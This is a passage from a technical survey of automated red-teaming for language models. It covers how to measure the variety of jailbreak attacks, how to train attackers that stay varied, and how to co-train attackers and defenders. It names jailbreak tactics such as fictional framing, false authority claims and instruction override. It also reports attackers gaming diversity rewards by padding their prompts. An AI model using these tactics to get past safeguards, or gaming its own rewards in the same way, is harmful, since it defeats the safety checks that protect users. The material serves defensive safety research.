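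A tactic count misses any tactic that isn't on the list, and using one label per attack doesn't show when an attack combines several tactics. GPT-4o may also have mislabeled some attacks.

This comparison doesn't show whether attackers should share weights with defenders, because the self-play setup differed in two ways: both roles used the same weights, and the defender kept learning, whereas the less varied attacker faced a fixed defender. Tava used separate models for the two roles and found that variety fell sooner against a fixed defender than against a learning one, so the defender's learning could explain much of the difference.

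### How surprising the attacks are

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one in ten. Liu and colleagues calculated the attacks' perplexity under the untrained base model to see whether training had produced attacks that this model would be unlikely to write. The self-play attacks had a perplexity of 24.74, compared with 8.62 for the other set.

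It is unclear which attacks the lower figure describes. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the attacker trained against a fixed defender in their main discussion, but to the untrained model in their detailed results. If the detailed results are right, the comparison shows only that training changed the attacker's writing. A model's own text tends to have fairly low perplexity under that model, so almost any training that changes the writing would raise the perplexity.

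High perplexity also doesn't mean that the attacks are varied. An attacker that sent the same strange paragraph every time could have high perplexity and no variety. In Liu and colleagues' results, adding supervised fine-tuning to self-play raised perplexity from 20.00 to 24.74, but embedding-based diversity fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.863. Compared with the untrained model, whose diversity was 0.832, perplexity nearly tripled while embedding-based diversity rose by less than 5%.

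### When the measures disagree

La Malfa and colleagues used two of these measures to compare attackers from Self-RedTeam with attackers from ABS, which trains a separate adapter for each role. In the first four columns of numbers, lower values mean more varied attacks.

| Model size | Self-BLEU: Self-RedTeam | Self-BLEU: ABS | Cosine: Self-RedTeam | Cosine: ABS | Tokens per attack: Self-RedTeam | Tokens per attack: ABS |
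|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.785 | 0.714 | 0.281 | 0.310 | 59 | 233 |
| 7B | 0.670 | 0.646 | 0.242 | 0.201 | 90 | 251 |
| 14B | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.206 | 0.210 | 122 | 136 |

ABS scores better than Self-RedTeam on Self-BLEU at every model size. It scores better on cosine similarity only at 7B, and Self-RedTeam scores slightly better at the other two sizes. La Malfa and colleagues call the cosine figures broadly comparable and conclude that the methods produce attacks with similar meanings but different wording.

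The 3B comparison is hard to interpret because the ABS attacks were almost four times as long, and Tava's results suggest that longer attacks have more similar embeddings. ABS might therefore have had the lower cosine similarity if the attacks had been equally long. The 3B ABS attacks also sometimes contained leftover references to an "original prompt" or a "revised prompt", which could increase their similarity on either measure. The 14B comparison is easier to interpret because the attacks were close in length. At 14B, the ABS attacks shared fewer phrases with each other but were no more varied in meaning.

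La Malfa and colleagues also suggest that varied wording and greater length are the main reasons ABS attacks succeed more often. The table can't establish this, because an attacker that writes better disguises would probably also write longer and more varied prompts.

In Tava's runs, the disagreement was between embeddings and tactics. By embeddings alone, the attackers in the first and third runs looked about equally narrow, having kept 64% and 62% of their original variety by the end. But in the first run, 79% of successful attacks used a hypothetical or fictional frame. In the third, only 32% did, while 30% used a harmless-looking backstory, 19% asked for the content in another format and 17% tried to override the defender's instructions. The effective number of tactics was about 2 in the first run and 4 in the third.

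This may be partly because Tava measured distances between attacks on the same request but counted tactics across all requests. An attacker that always used fiction for one topic and always changed the format for another would look narrow by the first method and varied by the second. The tactic labels are also rough, because Tava assigned them by matching each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions in the same embedding space.

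Averaging the measures hides these disagreements. *MTSA* (2025) averages a Self-BLEU score and an embedding score into a single figure. For the 3B models in the table, the average of 1 − Self-BLEU and 1 − cosine similarity would be 0.47 for Self-RedTeam and 0.49 for ABS, even though the two measures rank the methods in opposite order.

Even when the wording and embedding scores agree, they don't show that the tactics vary. An attacker could set one request in a play, the next in a novel and the next in a film script, with new characters and vocabulary each time. A defender that learned to look past fictional framing would resist all of them. *X-Teaming* therefore also compares the attacker's plans.

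 For each harmful goal, *X-Teaming* (2025) takes ten plans at random and measures how much their personas, contexts and approaches differ.

### Variety that comes from the seeds

Attacks generated from different seeds differ partly because the seeds differ. An attacker that copied its seeds word for word would seem to produce varied attacks, but all the variety would come from the seeds.

Averaging the distance over all pairs of attacks can hide the fact that an attacker repeats the same attack for each seed. Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks for each of 100 seeds. The average embedding distance is 0.2 between attacks for the same seed and 0.8 between attacks for different seeds. Fewer than 1% of all pairs share a seed, so the overall average is 0.795. If the attacker then wrote eight identical attacks for every seed, and the distances between seeds stayed the same, the overall average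 would fall only to 0.793.

Tava avoids this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests. Tava averages the distances between the attacks on each request, adds up these averages, and divides the sum by the same sum for the untrained attacker. It excludes one request because the untrained attacker wrote too few valid attacks for it. A result of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter.

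Seeds also make it harder to interpret Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied, as measured by embeddings, than those of the attacker with a fixed defender. That attacker often wrote about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed, so it lost variety that an attacker more faithful to the seeds would have kept. Some of the 17.8% may therefore reflect faithfulness to the seeds rather than a wider range of tactics. The tactic labels are less open to this problem because GPT-4o judged how the attacker had changed each seed.

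*PersonaTeaming* measures the distance between each successful prompt and its seed, which shows how much the attacker contributed. But an attacker that added the same long story to every seed would also produce prompts far from their seeds, so measuring this distance can't replace comparing several attacks on the same seed.

### Variety among attacks that fail

Suppose an attacker divides 100 attacks equally among five tactics and only one tactic works. The effective number of tactics is 5 if the builder counts every attack, but 1 if only successes count. The four failing tactics expose no weaknesses, so their variety doesn't measure how many weaknesses the attacker can find.

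Tava found that, from the first round of training onward, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. Liu and colleagues' effective number of 4.6 covers all the sampled attacks, including failed ones, so it could be lower for successful attacks alone.

Some studies measure diversity only among successful attacks. *PLAGUE* (2025) calculates embedding diversity separately for each harmful goal and includes only goals with at least two successful attacks. *X-Teaming* compares three successful attacks for each of 40 goals. This keeps varied but ineffective attacks from raising the score, but it also leaves out goals on which the attacker rarely or never succeeds, where a wider range of tactics might help most.

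A weak attacker may also have too few successes to measure how varied they are. Tava's untrained attackers had only 20 in total, 65% of which asked for the content in another format. One more success could have changed that share by several points. The last three rounds of training produced 5,616 successes, so the shares from those rounds are much more precise. Builders should report the number of successes and the share of goals covered alongside any measure of how varied the successes are.

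### Human judgement and better defenders

*Echoes in AI* (2025) tested several measures against people's judgements of how similar story plots were. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.50 for embedding similarity, 0.33 for Self-BLEU, 0.23 for n-gram diversity and 0.07 for how well the texts compressed. GPT-4's comparisons of the plots matched people's judgements better than any of these measures.

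Two stories can share a plot without sharing many words, somewhat as two attacks can share a tactic. The results therefore give some reason to trust embeddings over Self-BLEU, and a language model's labels over both. The same ranking may not hold for jailbreaks, and Tava collected no human labels that could test this. People's ratings are also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* cites earlier work by Tevet and Berant, who found that people often confuse the quality of a set of texts with its variety.

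For safety training, it matters more whether varied attacks produce better defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a narrow attacker may leave its defender vulnerable to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because their least varied attacks came from self-play without hidden reasoning. The table gives attack success rates (%) against Qwen defenders trained without supervised fine-tuning.

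| Test | 3B: with reasoning | 3B: without | 7B: with reasoning | 7B: without | 14B: with reasoning | 14B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 51.0 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 30.8 |
| Do Anything Now | 12.7 | 16.8 | 5.8 | 17.1 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Defenders trained against the less varied attacker did worse on Do Anything Now at all three sizes, but the other two tests show no consistent pattern. Do Anything Now consists of persona jailbreaks, which probably differ more from the training prompts than WildJailbreak's prompts do, so the result fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion. It isn't strong evidence, because these defenders had also lost their hidden reasoning, which could have made them worse at recognising persona jailbreaks regardless of the attacks they had trained on.

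## Training for varied attacks

An attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by varying its attacks. Researchers have tried to change this by rewarding novelty, assigning the attacker many goals, sampling attacks in proportion to their reward, keeping the best attack in each category, and retraining the target so that old attacks stop working. Most of these attackers trained against a fixed target, so there is more evidence about the attacks than about how much they help a defender.

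### Why one reliable attack wins

Suppose an attacker knows two attacks. Attack A succeeds 50% of the time and attack B 45%. If the attacker uses A with probability p and B otherwise, its average reward is

0.50p + 0.45(1 − p) = 0.45 + 0.05p

which is highest when p is 1. Using the two equally often would cost the attacker only 2.5 percentage points of success, and the defender would get practice against both. But the reward includes only the cost, so training favors A for as long as A has any advantage.

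The imbalance also grows by itself. As the attacker uses A more, B appears in fewer training examples and has fewer chances to earn reward, until the attacker uses only A. With small batches, the attacker can end up using only B instead if B happens to do better early on.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of training one language model to attack another, but the trained model's attacks lacked variety. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when they repeated the approach in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They suggest this happens because training reinforces the few attacks that work until the attacker writes little else, and because the reward doesn't encourage attacks it hasn't tried.

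### What a drift penalty can preserve

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model the attacker started from. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(attacker, reference)

where the KL divergence measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As at AdvGame's equilibrium, the best policy gives each attack a probability proportional to

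(its probability under the reference model) × e^(r/β)

where r is the attack's success rate.

Suppose the reference model writes attack A 1% of the time, attack B 1% of the time, and prompts that never work the rest of the time. The best policy then depends on β as follows.

| β | Attack A | Attack B | Prompts that never work | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 8% | 82% | 9% |
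| 0.1 | 44% | 27% | 29% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 50% |

A strong penalty keeps A and B nearly balanced, but most of the attacker's prompts are useless. With a weak penalty, the attacker uses A almost exclusively. At an intermediate value, β = 0.05, it still uses B fairly often, and its success rate barely drops. This works because the two attacks have similar success rates and the reference model writes both equally often. If the reference model wrote B a thousand times less often than A, B would remain at least a thousand times rarer at every β. The penalty can preserve variety present at the start, but it doesn't reward new kinds of attack.

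Hong and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the attacks more varied but much less effective. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained AdvGRPO's attacker with a drift penalty, but the attacker still ended up presenting almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

### Paying for novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, adds bonuses to the attacker's reward:

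success − β × drift − λ₀ × log π(attack) + λ₁ × B₁ + λ₂ × B₂

The λ terms are weights. The term with log π(attack) is an entropy bonus. It is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write, which keeps the attacker's output random. B₁ and B₂ reward novelty. B₁ falls as an attack shares more word sequences with the attacks written so far in training (measured by Self-BLEU), and B₂ falls as the attack's embedding becomes more similar to theirs. The reward for an attack therefore falls each time the attacker repeats it.

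A simplified novelty penalty shows how this changes the two-attack example. Suppose each attack loses λ times the share of past attacks that were the same. If A makes up a share p of past attacks, A scores 0.50 − λp and B scores 0.45 − λ(1 − p). The scores are equal when

p = 0.5 + 0.025/λ

A settles at 75% of the attacks when λ is 0.1 and at 55% when λ is 0.5. If λ is below 0.05, the penalty is too small to matter and the attacker uses only A. If λ is above 0.95, the penalty is too large, because a new prompt that never works would score higher than either attack.

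Hong and colleagues began with a very small attacker, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It added a few words to the start of a film review so that another copy of GPT-2 would continue it with toxic text. The curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its attacks were clearly more varied in wording and meaning. Against instruction-following models, including the 7-billion-parameter Dolly, it was both more varied and more successful. An attacker rewarded for drawing varied replies from the target produced less varied attacks, because it could keep using attacks that already drew varied replies.

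These experiments used fixed targets, and the measurements covered every attack written during training. In co-training, an attacker could use only one attack for a hundred steps and then only another for the next hundred. Its attacks would look varied over the whole run, but the defender would practise against one at a time and might forget the other. Keeping old attacks in the defender's training data would reduce this risk.

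In one comparison, defenders trained on attacks found with a novelty bonus were about as robust as defenders trained on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, trained attackers with several methods, then fine-tuned four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to refuse the attacks each method had found. They tested the results with attacks from six methods. The average attack success rate was 60.4% before fine-tuning, 18.5% after fine-tuning on attacks from ordinary reinforcement learning, and 17.1% after fine-tuning on attacks from a method with a novelty bonus. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison isn't a clean test of novelty bonuses, because the two attackers used different learning algorithms and the bonus rewarded novelty only in embeddings.

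### More randomness, same tactic

An entropy bonus is simpler than a novelty bonus because it doesn't require a record of past attacks, but it can make the wording more random without changing the tactic. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by training three 14B Qwen attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first had no protection against falling entropy. The second had an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker tends to commit to a strategy. The third used OPEFO, a method that rescales each update so that changes that raise entropy balance changes that lower it. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per request.

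| | No protection | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered attack success by about ten points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the attackers with OPEFO or no protection nearly always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel. The entropy bonus added documentaries, screenplays and training courses, which still place the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. The bonus was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent.

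Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the collapse happens at the level of strategy, so a remedy has to reward different strategies. They didn't test either entropy method in co-training.

### Separating goals from attacks

A developer can assign the attacker different kinds of harm instead of waiting for it to discover them. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) generate a large set of goals, then train an attacker to write an effective attack for whichever goal it receives.

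A language model can generate the goals from a few examples, hundreds at a time, or extract them from existing collections of human attacks. It also writes a success criterion for each goal. In one prompt-injection task, the goal is to make the target persuade the user to exercise every day, and the judge checks whether the reply urges daily exercise. The attacker's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". For jailbreaks, this probability makes up half the success reward, and a general moderation classifier provides the other half.

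An attacker rewarded only for eliciting toxic replies can succeed every time with the same attack. If each goal has its own criterion, the attacker has to adapt its attack to the goal to earn the full reward. Another reward keeps each attack close to an example written for its goal. This works like a drift penalty with a separate reference point for each goal.

Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker still learned only a small set of tactics, even though its attacks did well on standard diversity measures. An attacker can use the same disguise for many different goals, so the researchers had theirs write several attacks in a row for one goal, each time with its earlier attempts as input. They rewarded later attacks for succeeding and for differing from those attempts in style or tactic. They report that the attacks were highly effective and considerably more diverse than those from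 earlier general methods.

They trained only the attacker in their experiments, although they recommend combining any kind of red teaming with training the target. Systems such as Self-RedTeam and AdvGame already take their goals from seed prompts, so the reward for changing tactics would be the more useful addition.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues approached the problem differently, in work presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample each output in proportion to a positive score instead of searching for the highest score. As Yun and colleagues describe the method, an attack x has the score

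R(x) = (its probability under the reference model) × e^(r/β)

and training reduces the loss

(log π(x) + log Z − log R(x))²

where π(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x, and Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the loss is zero for every attack, then π(x) = R(x)/Z, so an attack with twice the score appears twice as often.

This is exactly the best policy under the drift penalty, so training a GFlowNet leads toward the same mix of attacks as in the earlier table. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses attacks that the attacker has just written, so once B becomes rare, it hardly ever appears in the data. The GFlowNet loss also works on stored attacks. Suppose β is 0.05, so that the target mix is 73% A and 27% B, but the attacker currently writes 90% A and 10% B. If Z is correct, the loss is about 0.04 for A and 0.97 for B, so training on a stored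 copy of B strongly pushes the attacker to write B more often.

In tests by Yun and colleagues, fine-tuning the target model on GFlowNet attacks reduced the average attack success rate to 9.0%, about half the rate after fine-tuning on attacks found with a novelty bonus. The target stayed fixed while the attacker trained and learned to refuse the attacks only afterwards.

The attacks were still narrow. In a sample that Yun and colleagues published, every GFlowNet attack was a question about how to find out where someone lives or is staying. These attacks still scored fairly high on embedding-based diversity, so Yun and colleagues added a measure based on the category of harm that a safety classifier assigns to each attack. They think the attacker mostly produces variations of easy attacks and seldom explores harder ones. Storing attacks can only help with those the attacker has already found.

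### An archive with a place for each category

Another way to protect weaker attacks is to stop them from competing with stronger attacks of a different kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan et al., 2024) uses quality-diversity search, which resembles a genetic algorithm in that it repeatedly alters existing attacks and keeps the better versions. It stores them in an archive with a separate place for each category, which might combine a kind of harm with a style of attack.

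A new attack has to beat only the attack already stored in its category. If attack A uses fiction and attack B claims authority, both stay in the archive, even though A succeeds more often. Developers can then train the defender on attacks drawn equally from every category. *Ruby Teaming* (2024) adds a memory to the search, and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) belongs to the same line of work.

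The main drawback of Rainbow Teaming is that someone has to choose the categories, and Beutel and colleagues note that it needs more of this curation than their own method. Its archive can be full and still lack a tactic that nobody listed. In co-training, the success rates recorded in the archive would also go out of date as the defender improved, so the builder would have to keep retesting the stored attacks.

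### Making old attacks stop paying

Active Attacks, a method from Yun and colleagues, changes the target between rounds while keeping the attacker's objective the same. In each round, the attacker trains against the target, and the procedure saves every prompt that draws a harmful reply. The target then writes a refusal to each saved prompt and learns from these examples by supervised fine-tuning. Before the next round, the procedure resets the attacker to its starting point and empties its store of recent attacks. The saved prompts from all rounds together provide the training data for the final defender.

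In the two-attack example, the attacker would find A in the first round. If fine-tuning then cut A's success rate from 50% to 5%, B would become the better attack at 45%, even without a bonus for variety. Resetting the attacker matters because an attacker that wrote almost only A would be slow to discover that B now worked better. The default is five rounds, and the variety of the attacks rose with each round before levelling off. The extra fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

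The table compares the final defenders, with results averaged over the four target models. Each row is a defender fine-tuned on one method's attacks, and each column gives the ASR (%) of one method's attacks against it. The Active Attacks attacker also used the GFlowNet objective.

| Defender fine-tuned on attacks from | Ordinary RL | Novelty bonus | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
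| Nothing (original model) | 92.2 | 81.5 | 96.6 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.2 | 55.0 |
| Novelty bonus | 13.4 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| GFlowNet | 6.6 | 16.4 | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| Active Attacks | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every defender resisted nearly all attacks from the method that trained it, so testing each one only against its own attacker would have made them look equally safe. They differed in how well they resisted attacks from the other methods, shown in the other columns. Active Attacks succeeded slightly less often than the GFlowNet against the original models, but it found attacks the other methods had missed.

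Yun and colleagues describe this result in their abstract as an improvement in cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. Both figures come from the smallest target, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but they measure attacks in opposite directions, so neither is a baseline for the other. GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on GFlowNet attacks. The ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero, and the 31.28% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs. Still, the advantage appears for all four targets, and the table supports the conclusion that the defender improved.

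The collected attacks also helped larger models. Yun and colleagues used prompts found against the 1.5B Qwen model to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model's average attack success rate (ASR) was 29.5% after training on GFlowNet attacks and 0.7% after training on Active Attacks. The test attacks came from the same group of methods, including Active Attacks itself, so an unrelated attacker might have found more weaknesses.

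The fine-tuning trains the target to refuse every saved prompt, and some of those prompts may be harmless. In one published example, the classifier labeled a question about how doctors treat tetanus as harmful specialised advice. The fine-tuned Qwen model kept its scores on six tests of general ability, but those tests don't measure whether it started refusing ordinary medical questions. Such classifier errors can also make the attacks look more varied, because each wrongly labeled question may add a new category.

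Most of the published attacks are barely disguised questions on different harmful topics, so Active Attacks may have widened the range of topics more than the range of tactics. Its attacker chooses its own topics, so the benefit could be smaller in a system like Self-RedTeam, where the topics come from seed prompts.

### How attackers game diversity rewards

An attacker can game a diversity reward like any other, raising the score without making its attacks more varied. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), by Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, documents this for prompt injection. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, tended to settle on one pattern for every goal. They then trained versions with different diversity rewards. The table shows how similar the resulting attacks were on three measures, where lower values should mean more variety.

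| Diversity reward | BLEU | Embeddings | Language-model judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each attacker scored very well on the measure it was trained on, and its attacks succeeded almost as often. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found much less variety than the scores suggested. The attacker trained with the BLEU reward varied its capitalization and wording. The one trained with the embedding reward began each attack with an irrelevant question, then gave the same core instruction. Measured by embeddings, the attacks trained with the BLEU reward were more alike than those trained with no diversity reward.

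The judge didn't detect the irrelevant questions either, since it gave those attacks a similarity of only 0.01. Combining BLEU with embeddings produced attacks with an embedding similarity of 0.18, while the plain goals, before any attacker rewrote them, had a similarity of 0.27. The attacks looked more different from each other than the goals did, which is a sign that the attacker had added unrelated material.

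A larger bonus doesn't solve this, as the two-attack example shows. Suppose that adding a random question to A lowers its success rate from 50% to 49% but makes it look completely new. The padded A then earns 0.49 plus the full bonus, while B, a real change of tactic, earns 0.45 plus the same bonus. The padded A scores higher however large the bonus is, so a bonus helps only if the measure of novelty distinguishes new tactics from padded versions of old ones.

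One possible check is to delete parts of a successful attack and run the target again. If the attack still works without its opening question, the question shouldn't count toward variety. This would require extra queries, including repeated trials because the target's replies vary, but it measures variety only in the parts the attack needs to succeed. Scrambled capital letters are easier to handle, since a program can convert everything to lower case before computing the score.

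RL-Hammer's diversity experiments used fixed targets and trained no defender. A defender trained on attacks padded to raise their diversity scores would mostly practise against one tactic.

### Using these methods in co-training

Co-training already does part of what Active Attacks does, because the defender learns to resist the attacks it has just seen. This may be why Tava's attackers lost variety more slowly against a learning defender. Active Attacks adds a fresh attacker in each round and a permanent collection of every attack that worked.

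However, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an untrained attacker gives the defender little to learn from. Resetting the attacker could bring this problem back in every round, and the new attacker would face a stronger defender each time. Yun and colleagues avoid this by keeping the target fixed while the new attacker trains. A builder using alternating updates could do the same, or could reset the attacker to a saved version that has already learned to attack.

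Co-training could also reward new strategies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding such a reward to AdvGRPO. It would compare each attack with earlier ones or with others in its group. For example, if a group contains eight successful attacks, seven using fiction and one using a false claim of authority, and all eight earn the same reward, the attacker learns nothing from the group. A small bonus for using a tactic that is rare in the group would change this. If the rewards are added before normalizing, the unusual attack's advantage becomes about +2.6 and the others' about −0.4, however small the bonus. Training would then favor the neglected tactic when it works as well as the common one. An attack mislabeled as using a rare tactic would get the same large advantage, so the labels would have to be reliable.

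Bullwinkel and colleagues also propose giving the attacker several different sets of instructions during training. In RL-Hammer, separate training runs sometimes produced different tactics, so several narrow attackers could together provide varied practice, though each would have to be trained. Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks from a single attacker by having it face many defenders.

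If the attacker stays narrow despite these measures, the builder can add jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training or stop training earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the defender checkpoint from when the attacker's success levelled off, reasoning that further training would improve neither model and might overfit the defender to the attacker's few strategies.

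## Varying the defenders the attacker faces

An attacker that trains against one defender needs to learn only the attacks that beat that defender. A builder can encourage more varied attacks by training the attacker against past versions of the defender or several defenders at once, instead of rewarding variety directly. The idea comes from older research on programs that learned games by playing each other. Those programs often stopped improving because each settled into play that suited the other.

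### Mutually convenient play

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, used a deliberately crude method to train a small neural network to play backgammon. Their program started with a champion whose weights were all zero. It repeatedly copied the champion, changed the copy's weights slightly at random, and played the two against each other. If the copy won enough games, the program moved the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program trained on human experts' preferences.

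This was surprising because self-play had often failed in other games. Pollack and Blair explain those failures by treating learning itself as a game between a teacher who looks for weaknesses and a student who tries to avoid correction. In their program, the altered copy is the teacher and the champion is the student. The champion keeps its weights as long as the copy can't beat it. In chess, a champion could keep its weights without playing well, by steering every game toward a draw. In games without draws, two players could take turns losing on purpose with poor opening moves. They could also stick to one style of play, so that their weaknesses in other styles are never exposed.

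Pollack and Blair call these outcomes "mediocre stable states". They are Nash equilibria of the learning game, even though both sides play badly. Ficici and Pollack wrote about the same problem in 1998. According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), which cites their work, the difficulty is avoiding both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which both sides stop innovating.

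Backgammon may avoid this problem because it has no draws and the dice keep leading players into unfamiliar positions. Either player can also still win from most positions. In Pollack and Blair's simulations, a player's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides' pieces could still interfere with each other. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the rules.

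Pollack and Blair were partly responding to Gerald Tesauro, who had trained a strong backgammon network by self-play in 1992. They believed they had roughly matched his early results without his learning algorithm, which suggested that much of his success came from the game and the self-play. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that his 1992 networks did substantially better than theirs against PUBEVAL. This weakens the claim that the algorithm mattered little, but it doesn't affect the account of how self-play gets stuck.

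Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes how a narrow style of play can sustain itself. Suppose games come in two styles, X and Y. A player that is good at X gains by steering games toward X, and the extra practice makes it even better at X. If its opponent is also learning, the opponent improves at X too, which gives the player less of an advantage there and a reason to try Y. But if both players can steer, both may specialise in X and never switch to Y.

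In most attacker–defender training, only the attacker chooses the style. The more it uses fiction, the better the defender gets at resisting fiction, and the more the attacker gains by switching to another style. This fits Tava's finding that attackers lost variety more slowly against a learning defender. The pressure to switch could be weaker in multi-turn conversations, where the defender's replies also affect what happens next.

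Blair and Pollack call the self-sustaining pattern "collusion", but they acknowledge anthropomorphising. The programs could not make an agreement. Each change that helped one program survive made the other's habits more advantageous.

### Learning one defence and forgetting another

Training can also keep changing both players without making either better. Ordinary self-play assumes a player that beats the latest opponent would also beat the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this fails in cyclic games, where each strategy's wins and losses against all the others average out to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always learns to beat its opponent's last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back.

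A defender that forgets how to resist earlier attacks can cycle in the same way. In an invented example, an attacker can use either fiction or false claims of authority. The defender fails against a style 60% of the time if none of its recent practice was against that style and 10% of the time if all of it was, with the failure rate falling linearly in between. In each round, the attacker uses whichever style works better, choosing fiction if they are equal. The table shows the failure rates (%) at the end of each round, first for a defender that trains only on the latest attacks and then for one that trains equally on the attacks from every round so far.

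| Round | Attacker's style | Latest only: fiction | Latest only: authority | All rounds: fiction | All rounds: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fiction | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | Authority | 60 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | Fiction | 10 | 60 | 27 | 43 |
| 4 | Authority | 60 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | Fiction | 10 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| 6 | Authority | 60 | 10 | 35 | 35 |
| 7 | Fiction | 10 | 60 | 31 | 39 |

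The defender that trains only on the latest attacks finishes every round with a 60% failure rate on one of the styles. Its training log still looks normal, because the ASR falls from 60% to 10% in each round before the attacker finds something else that works. Wallace and colleagues saw similar dips while training GPT-Red, but their defender probably wasn't forgetting earlier attacks, because its resistance to held-out prompt injections rose almost steadily. Forgetting would have made that resistance rise and fall as the defender's weakness moved from one style to another.

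The defender that trains on every round approaches a 35% failure rate against both styles, so the attacker gains almost nothing by switching. The rates don't fall further because the example assumes that practice against one style comes at the expense of the other. A real model may be able to learn both defences thoroughly, in which case training on old attacks would help it even more.

### Fictitious play

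Training against an opponent's whole history resembles fictitious play, a procedure from game theory. In each round, both players look at how often the opponent has made each move so far and choose the best reply to that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has played rock in half the rounds and scissors in the other half, the player would choose rock, which wins half the time and ties the other half. In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, each player's mixture of past moves approaches a Nash equilibrium.

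This result applies to the mixture, while the latest moves may keep cycling. A developer normally releases only the latest defender, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the released model even if training otherwise matched the theory. Training also departs from the theory because fictitious play requires each player to find the best reply, and a language model may not find it. For example, an attacker that never generates claims of authority can't choose that tactic, however many past defenders it faces.

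Self-play against only the latest opponent cycles indefinitely in rock-paper-scissors, even though the game is zero-sum. Pollack and Blair wrote that damaging cycles are specific to games that aren't zero-sum, because "appropriate use of self-play" leads to optimal play in zero-sum games. For that to be true, appropriate use must include something more than playing the latest opponent, such as averaging over past opponents.

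### Building a pool of opponents

In 1997, Rosin and Belew developed several ways of choosing opponents. Their "hall of fame" keeps strong players from earlier generations, and new players must face these as well as current ones. Blair and Pollack interpret this as a way to remove opportunities for collusion, since a habit that suits the current opponent may fail against an earlier one. Another technique, competitive fitness sharing, gives more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. If eight attacks beat the same defender, each gets one-eighth of a point, while an attack that is the only one to beat another defender gets a full point. A rare but useful attack can then survive even if it wins less often overall.

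A developer can keep a pool of past attackers to help the defender retain old defences, and a pool of past defenders to help the attacker retain old attacks, which it can use again if the defender loses its defences against them. Replacing the past attackers with a file of their successful attacks takes the least storage and compute, but a defender can learn to recognise the particular texts in the file. A saved attacker takes more of both, but it can write new attacks on new seed prompts, which makes memorising harder.

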